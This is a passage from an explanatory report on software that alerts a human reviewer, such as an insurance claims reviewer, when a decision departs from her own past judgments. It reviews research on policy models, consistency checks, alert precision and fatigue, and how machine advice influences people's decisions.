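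To fix this, they asked people which of two pictures looked more like a third. They then trained a model both to classify the pictures correctly and to place the picture people had chosen closer to the third than the one they had passed over. In an experiment, laypeople classified chest X-rays while seeing the nearest example with pneumonia and the nearest without it, but no prediction. They classified 79.1 percent correctly with examples from the new model, well above their accuracy with examples from an ordinary classifier. An insurer could ask its reviewer the same kind of question about her old claims, but similarity between claim files may be harder to learn than similarity between pictures.

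A new reviewer has no record for the assistant to search. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the person it helps. One version logs each decision a person makes and estimates her chance of error on a new case from her errors on the most similar earlier ones. It uses these estimates to choose what help to show her, if any, and sometimes tries a less familiar kind of help to learn its effect. Modiste can learn this quickly because it receives the right answer after every decision. A departure-flagging assistant has no right answers to learn from and must wait until the reviewer has built up a record. It could start with a model of her colleagues, but it would flag her for differing from them until it had enough of her own decisions.

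### Using a language model

Claim files are mostly text and pictures, which someone has to turn into numbers before a regression can use them. A language model can read the files directly. Developers can put examples of the reviewer's past decisions in the model's prompt, give it a summary of her record, or fine-tune it (train it further) on that record.

*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a summary and fine-tuning with an AI model as the reviewer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B graded answers by eleven language models as "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five collections covering medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and general exam subjects. Before answering, each model had to predict its grade.

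The smaller models did no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse, when they had no information about past grades. Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a report card that listed its most common grade in each collection. This raised average accuracy by up to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. They also fine-tuned four small models on past grades. Average accuracy rose by 52 points for a model with about 1 billion parameters, by 24 for one with 3 billion and by 7 for one with 8 billion. It fell by 2 points for the smallest of the four.

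Much of the improvement probably came from learning which grade was usual. The report card contained only that information, and the gains were largest for small models, whose grades varied least. A model that always gets "bad" in mathematics can predict its mathematics grades very well without learning how the grader judges individual answers. Similarly, if a reviewer approves 90 percent of claims, a policy model that always predicts approval would be right 90 percent of the time, but it would flag every rejection she made. Developers should therefore compare a policy model's accuracy with that of always predicting her most common decision, and check its accuracy on approvals and rejections separately.

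The experiment was harder than a policy model's usual task in one respect, because the models predicted grades for answers they had not yet written, while a policy model can read the whole file. But an AI grader applying fixed written criteria may be easier to predict than a person.

Each method has drawbacks. A summary makes every prompt longer, and when Ashley and colleagues shortened the report cards, accuracy fell notably. Fine-tuning avoids the long prompt, but the developer must either store a separate version of the model for each reviewer or accept that the model may get worse at other tasks. With separate versions, an insurer with 200 reviewers would need 200 of them and would have to retrain them all whenever it changed the reference period, which matters mainly for detecting drift.

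### Why no policy model can be perfectly accurate

Developers usually test a policy model by checking how often it correctly predicts decisions it has not seen. The reviewer's inconsistency limits how accurate the model can be, because random slips are unpredictable.

Suppose she has a usual answer to every case and slips at random in a share s of them. A perfect model of her usual answers would match her actual decisions in a share 1 − s. If she saw the same case twice, her two answers would agree when she slipped neither time or both times:

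repeat agreement = (1 − s)² + s²

Libby's bank officers gave matching answers to 89 percent of repeated cases. By this formula, they slipped about 6 percent of the time, and no model could have predicted more than about 94 percent of their answers. The limit is lower if the inconsistency comes from close calls. If the officers had been perfectly consistent in 78 percent of cases and flipped a coin in the other 22 percent, they would also have agreed with themselves 89 percent of the time, but the best possible model would have been right only 89 percent of the time.

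For ratings, a model's correlation with the reviewer's judgments can be no higher than the square root of the test-retest correlation. The pathologists' test-retest correlation was 0.61, so a model that captured everything stable in their judgments and none of the scatter would correlate with their ratings at √0.61, or 0.78.

An insurer can estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy by mixing some old claims back into the reviewer's queue and comparing her new answers with her original ones. Without that test, a developer cannot tell whether a model with 89 percent accuracy is missing part of her policy or has learned all of it. Pushing accuracy past the ceiling is counterproductive, because a model flexible enough to memorize her past slips will predict similar ones in the future and fail to flag them.

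### Checks that need no policy model

The assistant can detect some contradictions from the reviewer's answers alone. Suppose a reviewer who is deciding which claims to handle first puts claim A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking fits all three choices, so she would have to change at least one to be consistent.

Software can find such cycles by examining every set of three claims. This needs no training data, but it misses many mistakes. The three pairwise choices among three claims can form eight patterns, and only two are cycles, so a reviewer who flipped a coin each time would produce a cycle in only about a quarter of the sets. A cycle also doesn't show which of the three choices was the mistake.

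A similar check works for approve-or-reject decisions. If the reviewer rejected a claim that was at least as strong in every respect as one she approved, the two decisions conflict. Someone first has to decide what counts in a claim's favor. Most pairs of claims can't be checked this way because each claim is stronger than the other in some respect.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, measures how badly a whole set of comparisons conflicts. A person compares considerations two at a time and states how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose the insurance reviewer gives these answers, where each number shows how important the row is relative to the column:

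| | Photographs | Repair estimate | Claims history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Repair estimate | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Claims history | 2 | ½ | 1 |

She has called photographs twice as important as the repair estimate, the estimate twice as important as the claims history, and the claims history twice as important as photographs.

AHP looks for a weight for each consideration such that multiplying the table by the weights returns the same weights, scaled up by a number λ. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the largest possible λ equals n, the number of considerations. Any inconsistency makes it larger. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give Saaty's two formulas:

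consistency index: CI = (λ_max − n) / (n − 1)

consistency ratio: CR = CI / RI_n

RI_n is the average consistency index of randomly filled tables of the same size. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio near 1 means the answers are about as inconsistent as random ones. The usual limit is 0.10.

Each row of the reviewer's table adds up to 3.5, so equal weights solve the problem and λ_max is 3.5. Her consistency index is (3.5 − 3) / 2 = 0.25. RI is about 0.58 for three considerations, so the ratio is 0.43, far above the limit. If she reverses her last answer and calls photographs twice as important as the claims history, the cycle disappears and the ratio falls to 0.05. It stays above zero because her other two answers imply that photographs are four times as important as the history.

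Yang and colleagues used this check on a language model that was weighing the criteria for grading other models' answers. For each pair of criteria, the model indicated only which was more important, and the software entered the same fixed ratio each time. If the consistency ratio was too high, the model compared all the pairs again, using its earlier judgments and reasons as input. The software kept the new table only if its consistency ratio was lower.

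This procedure cannot make the answers less consistent, but it can make them worse, because a reviewer might remove a cycle by changing the one comparison she had right. She may also have trouble finding the conflict. An expert interviewed for *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported that people struggle to find the conflicting sets of three once there are more than four criteria. Five criteria form ten sets of three. *CritLens* presents a display that helps users locate the conflict and an algorithm that repairs the table automatically. The display fits the idea of a departure alert better, because the user still chooses the correction. The problem is also common among AI models, since only 57.3 percent of the tables that language models generated in the paper's tests met the consistency requirement.

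AHP tests the priorities the reviewer states, and the negotiators mentioned earlier showed that stated priorities can differ from the ones people use. She could answer consistently about photographs and repair estimates and still approve a claim that she would reject if she applied her own weights. The assistant needs a record of her decisions to catch that.

### How many alerts would be right?

Reviewers rarely slip, and the model of their policy also makes mistakes, so most alerts can be false even when the model is good.

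In a hypothetical example, a reviewer makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of which are slips. A model of her policy correctly predicts what she would decide on careful reflection 90 percent of the time, and the assistant alerts her whenever her decision differs from the prediction. The model is right about 45 of the 50 slips, which produces 45 true alerts, and wrong about 95 of the 950 sound decisions, which produces 95 false alerts. Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to real slips, is 45 out of 140, or 32 percent.

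The developer would test the model against the reviewer's 1,000 actual decisions and find that its predictions match 860 of them. This measured accuracy of 86 percent is lower than the model's real accuracy of 90 percent in this example, because the test counts most of the reviewer's slips as errors by the model.

The assistant can raise precision by withholding alerts when the model's confidence is low. Suppose the model is 98 percent accurate in the clearest 600 cases and 78 percent accurate in the other 400. If slips are spread evenly, 30 of them fall among the clear cases. Limiting alerts to those cases would produce about 29 true alerts and 11 false ones. Precision rises to 72 percent, but 21 slips pass without an alert instead of 5.

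The even spread is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Alert rule and location of slips | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Slips with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mismatches, slips spread evenly | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| Clear cases only, slips spread evenly | 29 | 11 | 72% | 21 |
| Clear cases only, 40 of 50 slips in hard cases | 10 | 12 | 45% | 40 |
| Clear cases only, 40 of 50 slips in clear cases | 39 | 11 | 78% | 11 |

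If most slips occur in hard cases, the threshold suppresses alerts where the reviewer needs them most. Keswani and colleagues found the most inconsistency in evenly balanced cases, but much of it came from close calls rather than slips. Slips from tiredness or a missed document can happen even in the simplest cases. Nobody has measured how real reviewers' slips divide between clear and hard cases, so an insurer would have to check a random sample of decisions that raised no alert.

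Precision also depends on how careful the reviewer is. If she made only 10 slips in 1,000 decisions, alerting her to every mismatch would produce 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 8 percent. Alerting her only in clear cases would raise precision to 33 percent. Alerts would therefore be less precise for more careful reviewers, unless their consistency also made their decisions much easier to predict.

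The threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If its confidence is 98 percent for those 600 cases but it is right in only 90 percent of them, precision falls back to 32 percent. Hauskrecht and colleagues rejected a standard method for converting their models' scores into probabilities because it sometimes gave misleading ones. Instead, they estimated the probabilities from how often physicians had placed the order in past cases with similar scores.

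### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested alerts about departures from learned practice on a large scale. These systems learn from many clinicians rather than one, so they flag an order that is unusual for the hospital's patients even if the physician who wrote it always handles such patients that way. Even so, the hospital tests are the best available evidence on how often an unusual decision turns out to be a mistake.

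Hauskrecht and colleagues trained their models on 2,878 heart surgery patients and applied them to 1,608 later ones. They chose 222 alerts, favoring strong ones, and asked 15 physicians, in groups of three, to judge them. A majority found 121 alerts, or 55 percent, useful. The share rose from 25 percent for the weakest alerts to 66 percent for the strongest. Physicians would have acted on 51 percent of all the alerts, nearly as many as they found useful.

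One useful alert concerned a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital ordered a week's supply, the patient stayed longer, and nobody renewed the order. Few physicians would defend that omission on a second look. One false alert concerned a patient who would normally have received the blood thinner heparin. This patient was bleeding and had gone back to surgery, but only the written notes recorded this, and the models did not use them. The bleeding was a broken-leg cue, obvious to anyone at the bedside. Both alerts also included the order the system predicted, which makes them closer to recommendations than to simple notices of a departure.

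The physicians often disagreed about which alerts were useful. Within the groups, any two physicians gave the same answer 59 to 80 percent of the time. The number of false alerts counted in such a study therefore partly reflects disagreement among the people judging them.

In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues extended the method to 24,658 stays in intensive care. They kept only the models that predicted orders well, about a fifth of the 1,297 they built. They also limited each type of alert in proportion to how often physicians normally placed the order. With a 5 percent limit, the system could raise at most about five omission alerts for a drug that physicians ordered 100 times. Physicians judged 52 percent of the alerts correct (66 percent for laboratory tests and 44 percent for drugs). In use, the system would have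 raised 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients.

The company MedAware sells a system that applies the same idea to prescriptions. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes an early test in which researchers reviewed 300 patient charts from 15,693 alerts. About 75 percent of the reviewed alerts identified possible medication errors. *Better medicine through machine learning* adds that the researchers considered three-quarters of those valid alerts clinically useful, or about 56 percent of all the alerts they reviewed. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) reports a later test on outpatient records from two American medical centers. Reviewers found 79.7 percent of a sample of 300 alerts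 clinically valid. The centers' existing alert software would have missed 68.2 percent of the problems that MedAware flagged.

All of these studies looked back at old records, so no physician had to respond to an alert in the middle of her work. Two hospitals in Israel have since run MedAware live:

| System and setting | Alerts judged valid or useful | Alerts followed by a change |
|---|---|---|
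| Heart surgery patients, old records | 55% | Not measured |
| Intensive care, old records | 52% | Not measured |
| MedAware, outpatients, old records | 80% | Not measured |
| MedAware, one hospital ward, live for 16 months | 85% | 43% |
| MedAware, a 600-bed hospital, live | 72% | 41% |

The ward was at Sheba Medical Center, where the system raised an alert for 0.4 percent of drug orders. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older system of fixed rules. The alerts were five times more relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescription changes, probably measured per alert.

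This is encouraging, but the share of alerts that caught slips may be lower than 43 percent. Sixty percent of the alerts on the ward came after the hospital had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed, so the original order may have been right when the physician wrote it. An insurance claim rarely changes in that way after the decision, so a claims assistant would lose this source of useful alerts. The live trials also had no comparison group of physicians working without the system, so physicians might have made some of the changes anyway. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review of the field, lists the Sheba trial as a single-center study with a restricted group of patients.

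It is hard to predict whether a model of one reviewer would do better than the hospital systems. It would not flag her settled habits as errors, which the hospital systems can do, but it would have less data. The hospital figures also count an alert as valid if other experts agree with it, whereas a departure alert is right only if the reviewer herself would reverse the decision after careful reflection.

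### Alert fatigue

People who receive many unhelpful alerts begin to dismiss them without much thought, a problem known as alert fatigue. Hospitals have the most experience with it because their prescribing software has long warned about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these warnings, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, because dismissing a false alert is the right response. Inappropriate overrides are more worrying, but their share of all overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, too widely to give a useful average. Only five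 of the studies examined what happened to patients.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding false alerts can become automatic, so that clinicians overlook true alerts as well. The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If that decline compounds, the fifth alert is about a quarter as likely to be accepted as the first. In British hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, although this evidence is partly self-reported and cannot establish the cause.

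If the reviewer in the earlier example decides 50 claims a day, an assistant that alerted her to every mismatch would interrupt her seven times a day, and about five of those alerts would be false. Limiting alerts to clear cases would reduce them to two a day, most of them true. These numbers are small by hospital standards, but she would learn within a week whether the alerts were usually worth reading.

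Software can also learn which alerts a person tends to dismiss and stop showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that this approach has shown promise only in single-site studies. The approach is risky for a departure-flagging assistant. A reviewer may dismiss alerts because they are wrong or because she dislikes being questioned, and the software can't tell which from her clicks. It could hide the alerts she most needs. Someone should check whether her dismissals were justified before the software suppresses a type of alert.

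### Weighing the cost of an interruption

A threshold based on precision alone does not account for how serious a mistake would be. An insurer might accept many false alerts to prevent a $50,000 mistake but very few to prevent a $50 one.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, put this cost into the design of an advice system called TeamRules. The expert decides first. The system then either stays silent or contradicts her with a recommendation. The expected loss from contradicting her is

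loss = p·V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p)·V(y, h) + α

Here y is the right answer, h is the reviewer's decision and ŷ is the system's advice. V is the loss from a wrong final decision, p is the chance that she accepts the advice, and α is the penalty for the time and effort she spends on the disagreement. If the system gives no advice, the loss is V(y, h). It gives advice only when doing so lowers the expected loss.

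For a yes-or-no decision in which any error costs 1, the rule has a simple form. If c is the chance that the advice is right, the system should speak only when

p·(2c − 1) > α

If the reviewer accepts half of all advice and dealing with ten disagreements is as bad as one error, α is 0.1 and advice is worth giving only when it has more than a 60 percent chance of being right. Advice that is more likely wrong than right is never worth giving, however small the interruption, because p, the chance that she accepts it, depends on how confident she and the system are, and not on whether the advice is right.

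A departure alert allows a different calculation, because its purpose is to make the reviewer look again and judge for herself. Let q be the chance that the alert points to a slip, r the chance that she then corrects it, and w the chance that a false alert leads her to spoil a sound decision. If a wrong decision costs L and an interruption costs k, the alert is worthwhile when

(q·r − (1 − q)·w)·L > k

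Suppose that, when alerted, the reviewer corrects 70 percent of real slips, spoils 5 percent of sound decisions and loses $10 worth of time per alert. If a wrong decision costs $500, an alert is worth showing when the chance of a slip is above about 9 percent. If a wrong decision costs $100, the chance must be above 20 percent. In the earlier example with an even spread, 16 percent of the alerts in the 400 hard cases flagged real slips. Those alerts would be worth showing if a wrong decision costs $500, but not if it costs $100.

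The conclusion depends heavily on the values of r and w, which are invented. If the reviewer cannot tell a slip from a sound decision, r and w are equal, and an alert must be right more than half the time, just like a recommendation. The assistant's log shows how often she changes her decision after an alert, but not whether the change was an improvement. An insurer would need a careful second review of some flagged claims to find out.

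Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. In one simulation, the expert diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90 percent of men but only 60 percent of women, and was highly confident about both. TeamRules rarely contradicted this expert, and 65 percent of its advice concerned women, although most patients were men. The expert accepted its advice about twice as often as advice from an ordinary system that gave advice whenever it disagreed. TeamRules improved more decisions with fewer interruptions, while the burden of the ordinary system's interruptions outweighed the benefit of its corrections.

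These results show that selective advice can help if people behave as the simulation assumes. Wolczynski and colleagues took their model of how people accept advice from earlier experiments, but no real physician used the system. TeamRules also needs the right answers to past cases, which a departure-flagging assistant does not have. Because it favors advice the expert is likely to accept, it would tend not to advise a stubborn expert, even where she is often wrong.

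The formula also assigns every interruption the same penalty. If the hospital evidence on repeated alerts is right, a false alert makes the reviewer less likely to take the next one seriously, as well as wasting the minute it takes to read. An assistant that accounted for this would require stronger evidence for each further alert on the same day.

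## Do alerts steer reviewers less than recommendations do?

Recommendations help people on average, but they also lead people to change some correct answers. A departure alert names no answer, so it might lead to fewer changes, both helpful and harmful. Experiments on machine advice partly support this. Help that only points to suspect decisions changes fewer decisions overall, but it can influence each suspect decision as strongly as a stated answer does.

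### What happens to a first decision

The simplest way to measure the influence of advice is to have people answer first, show them the machine's answer, and let them revise. Ben Green and Yiling Chen did this with bail decisions. Participants read about a defendant and estimated how likely he was to commit another crime or miss his court date if released before trial. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could update their own. This "Update" condition produced the most accurate human estimates in the experiment.

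*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) examined the same data case by case. (This is Yiling Chen again, not Daniel L. Chen, the economist who proposed the choice monitor.) In 66 percent of cases, the participant's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36 percent it was more accurate, and in 32 percent of those cases the participant's estimate got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

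Out of every 1,000 estimates, the algorithm was closer to the truth in about 340, the participant was closer in about 360, and the two were equally good in about 300. Even in the best arrangement Green and Chen tried, the algorithm's inferior advice made about 115 of those 360 estimates worse, or about one in nine of all estimates.

Because participants answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate for a case, it could not influence their first estimate, but it could still influence their final one. The same could happen with a departure alert, since a reviewer who reconsiders a correct decision may abandon it.

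### Why recommendations carry weight

The algorithm in that experiment gave a probability, whereas a recommendation names an action. Kentucky's bail courts show how much difference this can make. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research, judges saw a risk score for each defendant but no recommendation before June 2011. From then on, they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off pose similar risks, so if judges began to treat them differently after June 2011, the recommendation is the likely cause.

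Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the recommendation's effect from the prediction's. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright argues that mistakes have less serious consequences for the judge when there is a recommendation. If a defendant commits a crime after his release, the judge can point out that she followed the official advice.

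A departure alert gives a reviewer no such protection, because it is based on her own past decisions and not on an official view of the case. But it could create a different pressure. If she keeps a flagged decision and it turns out badly, the log will show that she ignored a warning. If her managers can read the log, her safest choice may be to reverse every flagged decision. Nobody has tested this, but if Albright is right about the judges, an insurer should expect its reviewers to think about blame too.

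Strong influence from an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. They would have made better decisions if the algorithm had influenced them more.

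### Suggestions that increase agreement

Recommendations can also make people agree with one another without making them more accurate. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 university volunteers to label surveillance-style videos. They marked when each event began and ended, named the type of event, and labeled it normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos from scratch and five others with an AI model's suggested segments and labels already on the screen.

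The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between annotators was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the consensus of the six people who labeled each video was almost the same in both conditions, at 0.64 and 0.63. The second comparison is weak evidence because each person's own labels counted toward the consensus, which inflates the scores and can hide small differences.

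Most of the added agreement concerned timing. With suggestions, the spread in people's end points for the same event fell by about 40 percent, while the variety of labels they gave to events hardly changed. The volunteers left only 24 percent of the suggested segments unchanged and relabeled half, but they deleted none. They may have adjusted the model's segments without asking whether each one should be there, and Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that active editing does not rule out this kind of anchoring.

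If an insurer introduced recommendations, its reviewers could also start to agree with each other more often. A manager might take this as proof of better decisions when the reviewers had only shifted their judgments toward the system's recommendations.

### Alerts that people believe too easily

The suggestions in the video study filled in an answer before anyone had looked. Duolingo, the language-learning company, ran an experiment with something closer to an alert. In a 2026 talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Duolingo engineer Angel Ortmann Lee described how proctors review recordings of the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that many universities accept for admission. Software alerts the proctor when unusual typing patterns suggest that a test taker is copying text instead of composing it.

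The researchers took old sessions in which nobody had cheated, attached fake alerts that pointed to specific moments, and put the sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the fake alerts, even though they regularly scored above 90 percent on the company's accuracy checks.

By the definitions used here, such an alert is a recommendation, because it gives the reviewer an answer, that this person cheated. But like a departure alert, it appears rarely, marks something as unusual and leaves the decision to an experienced person. The proctors also had good reason to trust it, since Lee reports a false-positive rate of only 1 percent for the detector. This suggests a drawback of high alert precision, which looked desirable in the earlier calculations. If nearly all alerts are right, a reviewer may stop checking them and accept the few that are wrong.

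The company then changed its instructions to proctors without changing the software. It told them that alerts were preliminary, that the final decision was theirs, and that they should find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. The share of alerts that proctors rejected rose from 50 to 71 percent for fake alerts and from 9 to 13 percent for genuine ones.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many alerts are false. If f is the share of false alerts and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the new guidelines reduce mistakes when

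0.21·f > 0.04·(1 − f)

which holds when more than 16 percent of alerts are false. In the earlier examples of departure alerts, between 22 and 92 percent were false, so a similar rule would probably help there. The insurance reviewer could have to name something in the file, such as the missing photographs, before she reversed a flagged decision. The company ran the two studies one after the other and did not assign proctors to the guidelines at random, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

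### Are people and machines better together?

Each of these studies covers one task, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis designed to update itself as new experiments appear, combines results from many tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which covered 106 experiments, found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the main results as Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations:

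| Comparison | Difference in performance |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

Simple algebra explains part of this. Suppose a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in a share h of cases, while the machine is right in a share a. When they disagree, she switches to the machine's answer with probability p, whether or not it is right. Each switch helps if the machine was right and hurts if she was. The share of cases in which only the machine is right, minus the share in which only she is right, always equals a − h. Her final accuracy is therefore

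h + p·(a − h)

The formula always puts a reviewer's accuracy with advice between her accuracy alone and the AI's. If the AI is better, she improves but ends up below it, as the people in the last row of the table did. If she is better, the formula predicts that advice will make her worse. In the experiments, advice instead improved the accuracy of people who were better than the AI, so they must have accepted its right answers more readily than its wrong ones.

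The average also varied by type of work. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. They found no clear overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so it now outperforms people in more tasks, and accurate recommendations can help reviewers more in those tasks.

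Another approach is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, then combine their answers with a fixed rule. This works best when the two make different mistakes, because the errors then tend to cancel out (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). In that paper's method, a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this method with giving people AI advice and reports that independent judgments lead to higher accuracy.

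When an assistant flags a departure from a reviewer's past judgments, the same reviewer takes the second look, knowing which decision was flagged. An insurer could instead send flagged claims to a colleague without saying what the first reviewer decided. That would remove the pressure on the first reviewer, but the colleague would apply her own standards, so the second review would no longer check the first reviewer's consistency.

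### The apartment experiment in detail

The apartment experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues is the closest comparison of the two kinds of help. Before estimating the 30 prices, participants practiced on ten other apartments and learned each one's true price. One group reviewed pairs that the software had picked at random, while the others got plain review, a machine price or chosen pairs (with or without the reason for the choice). Everyone who reviewed pairs saw 15.

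The pairs did not cover all 30 apartments, since the same apartment could appear up to three times. Participants with chosen pairs saw about 17 different apartments on average. The table therefore gives the share of estimates changed among all 30 apartments and among only those that participants saw again.

| Type of review | Changed, all 30 apartments | Changed, apartments seen again | Average fall in error |
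|---|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 29% | 29% | $8,000 (not significant) |
| Machine price | 67% | 67% | $105,000 |
| Random pairs | 29% | 44% | Under $1,000 (not significant) |
| Chosen pairs | 39% | 69% | $33,000 |
| Chosen pairs with a reason | 43% | 74% | $28,000 |

The machine price helped most, reducing error about three times as much as the chosen pairs did. A second look helped only when the software chose the pairs. When the pairs were random, people changed many of the estimates they saw again, but the changes did not make them more accurate. Adding the reason made no significant difference on any measure.

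Overall, the chosen pairs steered people less than the machine price did, because they led to fewer changes. But for the apartments that participants saw again, the chosen pairs led them to change 69 or 74 percent of their estimates, compared with 67 percent for the machine price. The average change was also at least as large, at $206,000 without a reason and $196,000 with one, compared with $179,000 for the machine price. The comparison is inexact because the machine price appeared beside every apartment, including those that participants had estimated well, while the pairs showed them suspect estimates. Still, it gives no reason to think that, once people look at an estimate again, pointing to a problem steers them less than stating an answer does.

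Most of the changes also went in the direction the software predicted, even among participants who received no reason. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspect that people could work out what the majority thought by comparing the two apartments. If you see that you priced a large apartment below a small one nearby, you hardly need to be told what is odd. A reviewer who can only approve or reject can just as easily tell which decision a departure alert favors.

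Each dollar of change reduced error less when participants saw pairs than when they saw the machine price. Dividing the average fall in error by the average size of the changes gives a rough measure of this. For every dollar participants moved their estimates, their error fell by about 59 cents with the machine price, 27 cents with chosen pairs, 24 cents with chosen pairs and a reason, and less than 1 cent with random pairs. A pair shows that two estimates are in the wrong order, but not which one is wrong or by how much. Some people must have raised one price when they should have lowered the other.

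Participants also tended to guess too low, and most of the machine price's extra benefit came from correcting this. Someone who undervalues every apartment by $300,000 can still rank them perfectly, so comparing her own answers cannot reveal the error, but a machine price can. The machine price improved ranking no more than either kind of chosen pairs did. With each method, the share of pairs that people put in the wrong order fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth.

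The two kinds of help also came from models trained on different data. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained the price model on the true prices of 357 other apartments, and its estimates were off by $143,200 on average. The model that chose the pairs was trained on 800 other people's judgments of which of two apartments cost more, and it predicted the majority's answer for 98.4 percent of pairs. Because the majority was usually right, the model also put 88.5 percent of pairs in the true order.

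A departure-flagging assistant would lack a crowd's knowledge because its policy model learns from one person. Alerts about a person's own past judgments would therefore probably have achieved less than the $33,000 improvement in this task.

Reviewing pairs also took longer. Participants reviewed single apartments faster than they had first estimated them, even with a machine price to consider, but those who received chosen pairs with no reason given spent more time on the review than on their original estimates. An insurer might accept the extra time for a few claims a day but not for every decision.

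Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tested much less accurate machine advice in a pilot study. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would commit another crime, and the advice was right only 58 percent of the time. It increased agreement among participants on some cases and reduced it on others, with no significant effect overall. In the cases where agreement fell, participants had often been right at first, and the wrong advice led them away from their answers.

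Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend future research on alerts about a person's own unusual decisions. They consider the chosen pairs a good starting point because they prompt people to make their own decisions consistent without specifying what to decide.

### Rare advice is more persuasive

Noti and Chen's experiment suggests that each message from an assistant may influence a reviewer more when messages are rare. They asked 1,096 people online to each estimate the risk posed by 50 defendants. Everyone estimated first, and then saw the algorithm's estimate for all, some or none of the defendants.

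In one condition, a second model decided when to show the advice. Noti and Chen had trained it on an earlier experiment to recognize when the algorithm would probably be closer to the truth than the person. It chose correctly 74 percent of the time and showed advice for 37 percent of defendants. In another condition, the advice appeared at random for about a third of defendants. A final group saw it exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth, which is possible only when the outcome is already known. The participants were real people, whereas Wolczynski and colleagues tested a similar idea with simulated experts.

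In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error. Influence is how far participants moved from their own estimate toward the algorithm's after seeing it.

| When the advice appeared | Accuracy | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | Not applicable |
| Always | 0.578 | 32% |
| At random | 0.578 | 77% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.622 | 81% |
| Exactly when it would help | 0.653 | 79% |

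The algorithm alone scored about 0.60, slightly worse than people who received well-timed advice. On another measure, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the algorithm did better than they did. Compared with constant advice, well-timed advice reduced the share of safe defendants whom people rated as high risk from 38 to 23 percent, but increased the share of risky defendants whom they rated as low risk from 42 to 51 percent.

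Participants followed occasional advice much more closely than constant advice, even when the occasional advice appeared at random. Within the random group, those who saw advice less often also tended to follow it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and regard rare advice as more valuable, but their experiment could not establish the cause. Participants may also have assumed that the advice appeared for a reason.

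In the earlier example of an assistant that flagged only clear cases, about 4 percent of decisions would trigger an alert, far fewer than in any of these groups. The assistant would therefore influence fewer decisions, but probably influence each one more strongly. If the scarcity effect extends that far, the reviewer would take each alert seriously, which is useful when it points to a slip, but she might also defer to a false alert.

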